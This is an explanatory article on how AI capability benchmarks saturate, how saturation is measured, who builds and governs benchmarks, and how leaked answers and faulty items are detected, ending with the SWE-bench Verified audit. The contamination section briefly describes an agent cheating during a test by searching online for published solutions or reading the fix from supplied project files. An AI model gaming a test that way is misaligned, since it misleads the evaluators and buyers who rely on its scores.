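# Who should design AI capability benchmarks when the old ones are saturated, and how benchmarks have been governed

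## What capability benchmarks are, who uses them and who makes them

An AI capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare what AI models can do. The tasks range from short reading questions to unsolved math problems and whole programs that a model must rebuild. Separate tests cover how a model tends to behave, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how much it helps its user.

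As AI models improve, the best models' scores on a benchmark cluster near the top of the scale, until the differences between them are smaller than the measurement error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks using an index of how tightly the top five models' scores cluster, and rated 29 as saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated. Someone then has to decide that the old test is no longer useful, write a harder one, pay for it, keep its answers secret and run it. This work is done by developers (companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), universities, independent testing organisations and public bodies. They differ in expertise, budget and what they stand to gain from the results.

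### One item, scored from start to finish

A benchmark consists of items, which are individual questions or tasks, and the reference answers its maker has accepted as correct. A scorer compares the model's output with the reference answer. The harness is the software around the model that sets the prompts, tools, memory and budget during the test. A leaderboard ranks the results.

A practice item from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of English understanding, shows how the parts work together. The premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the question is what caused this. Alternative 1 is that the sun was rising, and alternative 2 is that the grass was cut. To test a present-day chatbot, a harness would add an instruction to reply with a single digit and send the text to the model. If the model replies "1", the scorer matches this to the reference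 answer and records a point.

This item belongs to COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. COPA has 500 test items, so each correct answer adds 0.2 percentage points to the COPA score. SuperGLUE's overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores, so the same answer adds 0.025 points to it. Another task, which tests what a pronoun refers to, has only 146 test items, so a correct answer there adds about 0.086 points to the overall score, more than three times as much. The difference comes from the makers' decision to weight all tasks equally, which they made because they had no fairer rule, and not from the difficulty or importance of the questions.

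Scoring gets harder when the model can answer in its own words. A model that replies "sunrise, since a shadow needs a light source" has understood the question, but a scorer that looks for a digit will mark it wrong. Benchmark makers either restrict answers to forms that a program can mark or have another language model do the marking, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking such automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. This guidance for outside testers, from a group of national AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also warns that automation draws makers towards abilities that are easy to mark. SuperGLUE's makers, for example, ruled out some text-generation tasks because the available automatic measures agreed too poorly with human readers.

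### Terms for what goes wrong

Anyone can see public items, usually with their answers, so outsiders can inspect them and developers can train on them, on purpose or by accident. The maker keeps held-out items from the public and from developers, so that they are new to a model when it is tested.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers before being tested on it. The model can then answer from memory, and when it does, its score overstates how well it would do on questions it has not seen.

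The noise ceiling is the highest score an able and honest test-taker could expect, given the faulty items in the test. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 96%, and a model that scores 99% may well have learned the wrong answers.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the highest level any model has reached, and the gaps between them are too small to distinguish them statistically. When top scores cluster this closely but far below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may later end.

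A benchmark can avoid all these problems and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its maker says it measures.

### The life of a benchmark: GLUE and SuperGLUE

A benchmark usually goes through construction, adoption, optimisation and saturation, and then its makers repair or retire it. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), the predecessor of SuperGLUE, went through most of these stages in little more than a year.

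Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine existing English tasks. They reused existing datasets because researchers already accepted them as challenging. Entrants ran their systems on the test questions and uploaded the outputs to a website, which scored them, averaged the scores across tasks and ranked the systems. The makers kept the answers to several tasks private, but entrants had the questions, so those tests were only partly held out.

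Developers quickly adopted GLUE to show what their models could do. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on it, and Google's BERT scored 80.2. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), GLUE became a general marker of progress for the whole field of language processing. This use raises a question of construct validity, because GLUE has only nine tasks in one language, and a higher average on them is evidence of language understanding only as far as the tasks represent it.

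When a benchmark score matters, developers optimize for it. On GLUE's pronoun task, about 65% of the test items had the same answer, and for a long time many entrants submitted that answer for every item. Several groups then devised a rule of thumb for generating extra training examples, and the best score rose to 90.4% within months. The gain may reflect real skill with pronouns, skill at this particular task, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

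By early July 2019 the top GLUE score was 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although they had good evidence that machines still did not understand English. GLUE included a small diagnostic set of hand-made sentence pairs, scored on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Machines reached 0.42 on this set, and people reached 0.80.

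Passing the human score is a weaker sign of saturation than it seems, though. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition because models above the human level may still differ from one another. GLUE partly supports this, since its top score kept rising after passing the human score and was 90.8 in January 2021.

GLUE's makers issued a corrected version of one question-answering task because a flaw in its early release let systems solve an easier problem than the intended one. SuperGLUE later replaced GLUE. Its makers put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and rejected many because of licences, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They tested the rest on people and on a system built from BERT, and dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the system. They kept only the two hardest GLUE tasks.

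When the harder test, SuperGLUE, was released, the best model scored nearly 20 points below people, VentureBeat reported. Less than two years later, by early January 2021, models from Microsoft and Google had closed the gap. Microsoft reported a score of 89.9 for its model, DeBERTa, against 89.8 for people. By the arithmetic above, that difference is about four COPA items. Microsoft presented the result as a milestone but said the model was "by no means" at human-level intelligence in language.

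A saturated benchmark can still be informative. If the test is valid and the best models score near its ceiling, they can most likely do the task. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds tests and tracks AI progress, argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. Saturation becomes harmful when people keep using the scores to rank models that the test can no longer distinguish.

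### Who relies on the scores

Developers cite benchmark results when they launch products. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers issued with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. With so many to choose from, a developer can lead with the tests its model does well on. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced that the model had beaten its predecessor on every major test of reasoning (Fortune, 2025).

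For a decision about safety, the same developer instead needs to know the most a model could do in the wrong hands, such as in a cyberattack. A low score caused by a poorly written prompt would be falsely reassuring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore accepts that testers looking for this upper limit may adjust the prompts between runs, so that the model refuses less and understands the task better, as long as they record each change. Someone comparing two models on one fixed prompt would want to forbid these adjustments.

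Buyers want to know how AI will affect their own work. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success with AI were productivity improvements (55%) and cost reduction (51%). Leaderboards don't measure either directly. Two buyers with the same task may also need different scores. For example, one company that screens job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, while another may care most about screening out weak ones.

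Investors read the scores as signs of competitive position. Gemini 3's launch put it at the top of the popular leaderboard LMArena, and within a week Fortune (2025) described Wall Street analysts talking of a new leader in the race. PitchBook (2026), which supplies data to investors, cited Anthropic's 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on a coding benchmark when it rated how durable Anthropic's advantage was. The same note gave benchmark leads a half-life of six to twelve months and put more weight on the cost to customers of switching. A single round of testing gives investors little evidence of whether a lead will last.

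Governments buy AI systems, monitor them and regulate them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has an agreement to support AI evaluation when federal agencies procure systems. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a stricter standard than product launches require, calling for evidence that the results of model evaluations are sound, carry over to real conditions and can be reproduced.

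### Who makes the tests, and what the job requires

Four kinds of organisation make capability benchmarks. Developers write their own, such as OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of programming problems that was widely used and quickly saturated. Universities and open collaborations produced GLUE and SuperGLUE. Independent evaluators, such as Epoch AI and METR, test models without training competing ones. Together, these two built MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The fourth kind is public bodies and consortia. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

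The groups on this list overlap. Three of the eight people who wrote the SuperGLUE paper worked at Facebook AI Research or DeepMind, which both built AI models. Judging each maker against six requirements is more useful than sorting makers by type.

1. Subject expertise. SuperGLUE needed only questions that most college-educated English speakers could answer. Tests for current models need specialists, both to write items that are hard enough and to get the answers right. For GPQA, a set of advanced science questions from late 2023, several experts reviewed each question and tried those from other fields. Burnham credits that effort with helping the test last about two years.

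2. Money. Participants in an Epoch AI podcast discussed benchmarks that now cost millions of dollars to build, and Burnham suggested measuring such budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. Smaller sums matter as well. Tom Adamczewski, the main engineer on MirrorCode, thought that three engineers would have made the work much faster.

3. Access to unreleased models. SuperGLUE's makers screened out tasks that were too easy for BERT, and a test screened that way is sure to be hard only for the model used in the screening. A maker who can try draft items on the strongest unreleased systems will discard more of them. Access also decides whether a test can inform a release or only comment on it afterwards.

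4. Freedom from conflicts of interest. A developer that designs a test can gain from the choice of subject, the scoring rule or the date of publication. Academic work is not exempt. Akhtar and colleagues disclosed that some members of their research coalition had contributed to models or reported evaluations in the study, and one of the researchers acknowledged support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

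5. Speed. Many benchmarks now saturate within months. Models had mastered many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its makers had decided what to release. Burnham's remedy is to publish a small, hard sample first and see whether models solve it, whereas academic teams have tended to work in private for months towards a polished paper. Adamczewski guessed, with little confidence, that AI tools doubled his own pace.

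6. Openness to checking. Outsiders need to inspect items, rerun tests and see which settings produced a score. Faults are common: Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, from wrong answers to contamination, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Common habits for checking are still young. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from January 2026, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Openness also has a price, since every item that a maker publishes for inspection is an item that developers can train on.

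## Deciding whether a benchmark still tells models apart

Before anyone commissions a replacement for a benchmark, someone should show that the old one no longer tells models apart. Similar top scores are weak evidence of this, because the meaning of a gap depends on the number of items in the test. A lead of 2.6 percentage points is 26 more correct answers on a 1,000-item test but only one more on a 39-item test.

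### The saturation index, step by step

The index that Akhtar and colleagues used to rate benchmarks needs only the best score, the fifth-best score and the number of items.

1. Take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, as fractions.
2. Estimate how much luck could move that gap. This is its standard error: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]. Here n_eff, the "effective" number of items, is the square root of the real number.
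3. Divide the gap by the standard error to get R.
4. Compute the index as exp(−R²).

The index covers only the top five models because it is meant to show whether the benchmark can still rank the best ones. The formula in step 2 treats the items as a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions, so another sample would have given slightly different scores. Step 4 converts R, without changing the order of the benchmarks, to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the first and fifth models are tied.

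The square root is the oddest choice, since it makes a 400-item test count as 20 items and a 10,000-item test as 100. Akhtar and colleagues adopted it to keep test size from dominating the result.

They then sort the index into five bins. The last column below translates each bin back into R.

| Saturation | Index | Gap between first and fifth, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | under 0.32 |
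| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | under 0.01 | over 2.15 |

The study counts a benchmark as saturated if it falls in the high or very high bin. It also gives an ordinary 95% test, which treats the top models as statistically alike if R is below 1.96. That threshold corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so the test can't separate the first and fifth models even on most benchmarks in the "low" bin.

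### How much depends on counting the items

Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 400 items. With n_eff at 20, the standard error is 8.8 points, R is 0.34 and the index is 0.89, which is high saturation. With the same models and answers but n_eff at 400, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, R rises to 1.52 and the index drops to 0.10, which is low saturation.

Even with all 400 items, the 95% test can't distinguish the two models, because it requires a gap of 3.9 points. With only 20 effective items, the fifth model would have to score as low as about 70% for the test to distinguish it from the leader.

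Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks, and redoing their arithmetic with every item counted moves all five into a lower bin.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
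| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Test items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. This is a sound reason to count fewer items than a test contains, but it justifies a much smaller discount than the square-root rule applies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. That gives DROP the precision of roughly 1,000 independent questions, whereas the square-root rule would count it as 98. For MGSM, which has 250 math problems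 in ten versions each, the same calculation gives about 700, and the square-root rule gives 50.

The square root does make up for another weakness. Comparing the first and fifth models produces a gap even when all five are equally able. If they answer the same items and their errors are independent, luck alone will separate the best from the worst by about 1.6 standard errors on average. With all items counted, that gap gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark that cannot separate five equal models would be rated as barely saturated. On a 400-item test, the square root raises the index to about 0.87, but it also hides real differences. A fair threshold for the largest gap among five models is about 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.96. With all items counted as independent, the gap among the leaders on LiveCodeBench still exceeds that threshold, though the published index rates the benchmark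 as saturated.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reuses the index with its default square root and adds seven writing benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues warn that their error formula suits accuracy-like scores, and that scores from a judge model need separate error estimates. An index of 0.8 is best read as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, but it isn't enough to justify retiring it.

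### What a closer look involves

A leaderboard of averages leaves out the best evidence, which is how each model did on each item. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so much of the luck in the choice of items affects both models alike and cancels out in an item-by-item comparison. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is feasible.

In the example above, the first model has 12 more correct answers than the fifth. Suppose the first model alone solves 24 items and the fifth alone solves 12. The paired test then separates them at the 95% level, which the unpaired test could not do. For this example, the paired test separates the two models if the correlation between their item scores is above about 0.4. Because the paired test needs item-level results, whether a benchmark can still tell models apart may depend on whether anyone kept them.

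The more models are compared, the more likely it is that at least one pair will appear to differ by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the runs. The remedy is to test first whether the models differ at all, and then to compare pairs with a stricter threshold. When the paper applied this correction to six small open models tested on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the number of pairs that differed significantly fell from five of 15 to three.

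Item-level results also show how much of a benchmark still separates models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark of 406 items on Indian financial regulation, which its makers gave to twelve models. All twelve answered 143 items correctly and none answered another 5, so 148 items could not separate any two models. On the paper's measure of how well each item separates pairs of models, 134 items supplied 68.9% of the total. The makers concluded that covering a subject and separating models are different aims, and that expert time spent on items every competent model gets right helps only with coverage. A maker with item-level data could replace the items that don't separate models and keep the rest.

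Some other measures of separation also include weaker models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the best model with the median one and excludes four benchmarks on which the normalized gap is below 0.05. *Benchmark^2* (2026) multiplies the relative spread of the scores by the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than two points apart. It treats a result above 0.4 as good separation and below 0.2 as minimal. For the top five models on MATH-500, which score within one point of each other, this measure is zero, but adding a few old models would raise it. A benchmark can therefore pass on such a measure and still be useless for choosing among the top models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, accepts saturated benchmarks as a coarse filter but not for fine ranking. A coarse filter may be all a buyer needs to decide whether a cheap model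 is good enough.

### Sixty benchmarks and six hypotheses

Akhtar and colleagues studied which kinds of benchmark last. They started mainly with tests that developers cite in model reports, and kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They added others to fill gaps, for instance in multilingual testing. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, size, language and answer format, and each entry was checked in a second review.

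Of the 29 benchmarks they rated as saturated, 14 were in the very high bin. The saturated share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% among those over five. The team tested six hypotheses about the causes.

| Hypothesis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests more often saturated, but 16 months older on average |
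| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic tests | Expert tests less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones too new to judge |
| Closed answer formats saturate faster than open ones | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | Age, citations, mentions in developers' reports | A rise with age that is not significant; no significant link with popularity after adjusting for age |
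| Templated tests saturate faster than free-form ones | 14 templated, 46 free-form | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

The result on private tests matters most to a benchmark maker, because keeping a test secret is expensive. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues state under the heading "Myth Busting" that private test sets have no protective effect once the general character of the items is known. That claim is too firm for a sample of four private benchmarks, or even the eight counted in another version of the paper. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the data would fit any underlying saturation rate from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of training data so that scores aren't inflated, though a model that really improves at the task will saturate a secret test too.

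The finding on expert-written tests is more encouraging, but also fragile. The paper names ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, as tests that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. But the crowdsourced tests in the sample are significantly older, and splitting 60 benchmarks by both age and authorship leaves few in each group. Experts also tend to write harder questions, so the comparison can't show whether a maker who pays for experts is getting their judgement or just difficulty, which might be cheaper to get another way.

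Age is a weaker predictor than the two percentages suggest. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest, and the trend was not statistically significant. Stronger support for age comes from a regression that includes all the properties, in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. The regression explains about 88% of the variation in the index, but a close fit is easy to get with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks. The study also compares different benchmarks at one point in time instead of following each as it ages. It probably misses tests that developers dropped early, since most benchmarks had to appear in five reports to be included.

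Part of the result on test size follows from the formula itself. Scores of 93% and 90% give an index of 0.94 on a 100-item test and 0.56 on a 10,000-item test, because n_eff is in the standard error. Larger tests measure more finely, so the advice to write more items is sound, but it follows from elementary statistics, and the regression adds little independent evidence for it. The 148 dead items in the financial benchmark also show why the number of items alone is a poor target.

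### Saturated or only stagnant

The index measures how close the top models are to one another, not how close they are to the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Good estimates of the ceiling are rare, so the paper uses the best score so far instead, which always puts the leading model at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked examples although its top models score only about 79%, and the paper describes this as stagnation. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore includes at least some on which models had plenty of room to improve.

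The distinction affects what the maker should do next. The paper's slides give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a new kind of model can end. On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham described a similar jump on the science test GPQA when OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). A maker who had retired GPQA while scores were flat would have missed that jump. The same advance completely saturated some math benchmarks that their makers had thought were hard.

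Waiting is pointless, however, if faulty items are holding the scores down. When models cluster at 79%, the maker needs to find out whether the remaining 21% of the items are hard or wrong, and can't work this out from leaderboard averages.

### Whether saturation is bad news

The podcast's host put the pessimists' case to Burnham and Tom Adamczewski. FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took great effort to build but was nearing saturation within a year or two. New tests are expensive, and one that takes six months to prepare may be out of date by the time it is ready.

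Adamczewski answered that the benefits may grow along with the costs, since a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something very valuable. Burnham pointed out that benchmark makers had twice before found harder tasks after a jump in model ability saturated their tests, first around GPT-4 and again with reasoning models.

Burnham is right that even a test saturated on release is informative, but the pessimists are right about the expense. A test that lasts two years, as GPQA did, can be used to compare every model released in that time, while a score of 100% on the first day gives only one useful result. Hard tasks do not seem to be scarce. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares that the old recipe of text-only, easily graded questions that experts can answer within hours is obsolete. It also describes a trial in which models had to match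 the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture to the steps in its manual. In May 2026 the top models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI expects such alternatives to take more time and money.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. It is good news if the models have mastered the task, but if the test is too small or shallow to show differences that still exist, the field has lost a measurement and learned little. The leaderboard looks the same in both cases. On MATH-500, for example, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which looks like mastery, but the study also records contamination on that benchmark.

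*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) makes this objection to the index directly, arguing that comparing leaderboard scores does not reveal what in the dataset caused the saturation. For instance, models can sometimes pick the right option in a multiple-choice test with the question removed, and a high score on such a test is poor evidence of reasoning. Schmon goes further in *Measuring the Ruler*, arguing that whether a score supports a claim about ability depends on how developers trained and tuned the system. The same 95% may reflect reasoning in one model and test preparation in another. On this view, saturation is a reason to recheck the benchmark's validity before building a harder one.

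Confusing the two situations is riskiest for regulators. The slides call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled. They add that official lists of benchmarks are especially vulnerable, since governments often cannot update them as fast as the tests become outdated.

A saturated test may still be worth running to compare agents on measures other than accuracy. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and reproduce its results. They corrected the faulty tasks and released a 39-task version, on which the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%, a difference of one task. Agents with indistinguishable accuracy still differed in cost and in how consistently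 they succeeded on repeated runs.

Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting reached 94.9% with one harness and 51.3% with another. Nadgir and colleagues examined the reliability of five agents, which passed 93% of their runs on average but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. A company deciding when a person should check an agent's work would learn more from that mismatch than from another percentage point of accuracy. The mismatch does not make the accuracy ranking more informative, however, and with only 39 tasks, some of the other comparisons will be rough too.

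Developers and governments that assess dangerous capabilities can't change the question in this way. They need to know whether a new model is much more capable than the last, for example at cyberattacks, and a test on which both score nearly 100% can't show this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tries to work it out from how models solve the easy items. To recreate saturation from old data, the researchers kept only the items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. They then collected correct solutions to those items from the next half-year's models, including reasoning and tool use, and tried to predict from these transcripts how the newer models would do on harder items.

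The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models and four subjects, its squared prediction error was less than a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. Simpler signals, such as the length and style of the text, did not predict ability significantly better than the scores. Removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts made the predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical obstacle because developers of closed models often withhold that reasoning from outsiders.

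In math and science, the method also did no better than the scores alone in four of the ten periods that the researchers tested. Its estimates from the models of late 2024 were too low for the first reasoning models of early 2025. A regulator who relied on it then would have missed the kind of sudden advance that a safety assessment is meant to catch.

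## Checking for leaked answers and faulty questions

Benchmark designers have to check for both faulty questions and leaked answers. Faulty questions usually lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so one problem can mask the other. If top scores stop rising, the questions models still miss may be hard or faulty. A rapid rise in scores may mean that models have improved or that they were exposed to the answers beforehand.

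### How answers reach a model

Answers leak mainly through the internet text that developers use to train models, which includes public benchmark items and the papers and forum posts that discuss them. The answers can also be older than the benchmark. A coding test that draws on open-source projects reuses bugs that programmers publicly fixed years before, so a model can learn the fix without seeing the test.

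After this broad training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of selected examples. A purchased dataset may contain test items by accident, or a team may write close imitations of them. Teams can also fit the harness to a test, which inspecting the model would not reveal. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which describes a coding benchmark with regularly renewed items, reports that teams often developed and tuned their agent software on parts of the benchmark they were competing on.

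An agent can also find the answer during the test. If it has internet access, it may be able to search for the published solution, and in a coding test, the project files supplied by the tester may contain the fix. A model can cheat this way even if the test item wasn't in its training data, so the tester has to read the agent's logs or block its internet access.

Testing a closed model also sends the questions to its developer, because the model runs only on the developer's servers. A test set that its maker keeps unpublished but exposes in this way is called semi-private. The tester keeps the reference answers, but the developer could record the questions, have someone answer them and train the next model on the result. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but outsiders can rarely verify that it complies.

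### Four checks and what each can miss

The simplest check for leaked answers is text overlap, in which a developer searches the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test items. Outsiders can't do this for most leading models because they don't have the training data. The search also misses translations, paraphrases and worked discussions of the answer because it only finds exact wording.

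Measures of similarity catch more but are harder to interpret. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, which found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Memorization may explain much of that, but problems that appear often on the web are probably also easier. Benchmark makers can also check their own drafts for similarity. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which presents a coding benchmark of 100 newly written tasks, compares them with 93 public benchmark datasets. This kind of check can show that a new item is not a copy of an old one, but not what a model's training data contained.

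A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's maker puts in every file so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. A model that can complete the string from its beginning has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. This protection works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when someone copies the items to another site without the code. It also can't cover material that existed before the benchmark, such as the open-source projects used to build a coding test.

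A twin test is a new set of items that matches the old one in subject, style and difficulty. A model that has learned the old answers should do worse on the twin. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 school math problems that Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, wrote in 2024 to match GSM8k, then a standard test. Several model families scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all.

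Outsiders can run a twin test without seeing any training data, but someone has to write a second benchmark that closely matches the first. A small drop in score on the twin could be due to chance. With 1,000 items in each set and scores near 90%, the gap has to exceed about 2.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even a larger gap may only mean that the twin is a little harder. Once the twin is public, its answers can leak too.

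The most direct check is to give the model part of a benchmark item, or just its identifying number, and ask for the rest. If the model produces wording or code that nobody could guess, it has been exposed to the item before. Popular open-source code also appears in many places outside the benchmark, so the evidence is stronger if the tester checks how often the model reproduces similar code that isn't in the benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* summarizes work by Liang and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models reproduce the reference fixes in the coding benchmark SWE-bench far more often than matched code from outside it.

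If a model can't recall a benchmark item, that is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the item. Developers can train models not to recite text, and a partial memory can still help a model answer correctly. If a model does recall an item, the test doesn't show how much the memory raised its score.

### SWE-bench and OpenAI's Verified set

SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released in 2023, turned out to have both leaked answers and faulty items. Each of its 2,294 items comes from a repair to one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Someone reported a problem on GitHub, the website where the projects keep their code, and a programmer fixed it and supplied tests for the fix.

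1. The harness restores the project's code to its state before the repair.
2. The model reads the problem report and the code, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It sees neither the tests nor the programmer's own patch, which serves as the reference answer.
3. The harness applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed on the old code and should now pass. The other passed on the old code and should still pass, which confirms that the patch broke nothing else.
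4. The model earns the point only if every test passes.

The tests are the weak part of this design. Programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for other correct ones. Some reports were also too vague to identify the intended fix, and some tests failed because of the computer they ran on.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty items from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 items, with three reviewers for each, and in August OpenAI released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presents the set as joint work with SWE-bench's makers. OpenAI also published the reviewers' annotations so outsiders could check the selection. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set.

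Developers soon made Verified the standard coding score in their launch announcements, but they did not all run the same items. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 items, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI runs 484. Each left out the items that did not work reliably on its systems. A score of 75% on 477 items falls to about 72% if the missing 23 count as failures, which is a larger difference than many of the gaps on the leaderboard.

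### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the items caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, reports an audit of 138 items, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

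They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches over details the problem report never mentioned. For example, one item from the code checker pylint involves adding a new feature, and its tests load a function called `get_annotation`. The report doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for work the report didn't describe. An item from the math library SymPy describes one bug, but the programmer's original patch fixed three, and the tests cover all three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

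These percentages correspond to 49 narrow items, 26 wide ones and 7 others, for a total of 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody can pass those 82 honestly, the noise ceiling is 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, was only 13 or 14 items below that, leaving little room to measure further progress.

But OpenAI chose the 138 items because o3 kept failing them, and items with impossible tests are bound to be overrepresented in such a group. The 59.4% therefore can't be extended to the other 362 items or taken to mean that most of SWE-bench Verified is broken. The audit didn't clear those 362 items either. Their tests accept at least some patches, since o3 passed them, but they may also accept bad ones.

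METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents that wrote the patches dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do, but a buyer who reads a 60% score as 60% of problems solved would be too optimistic.

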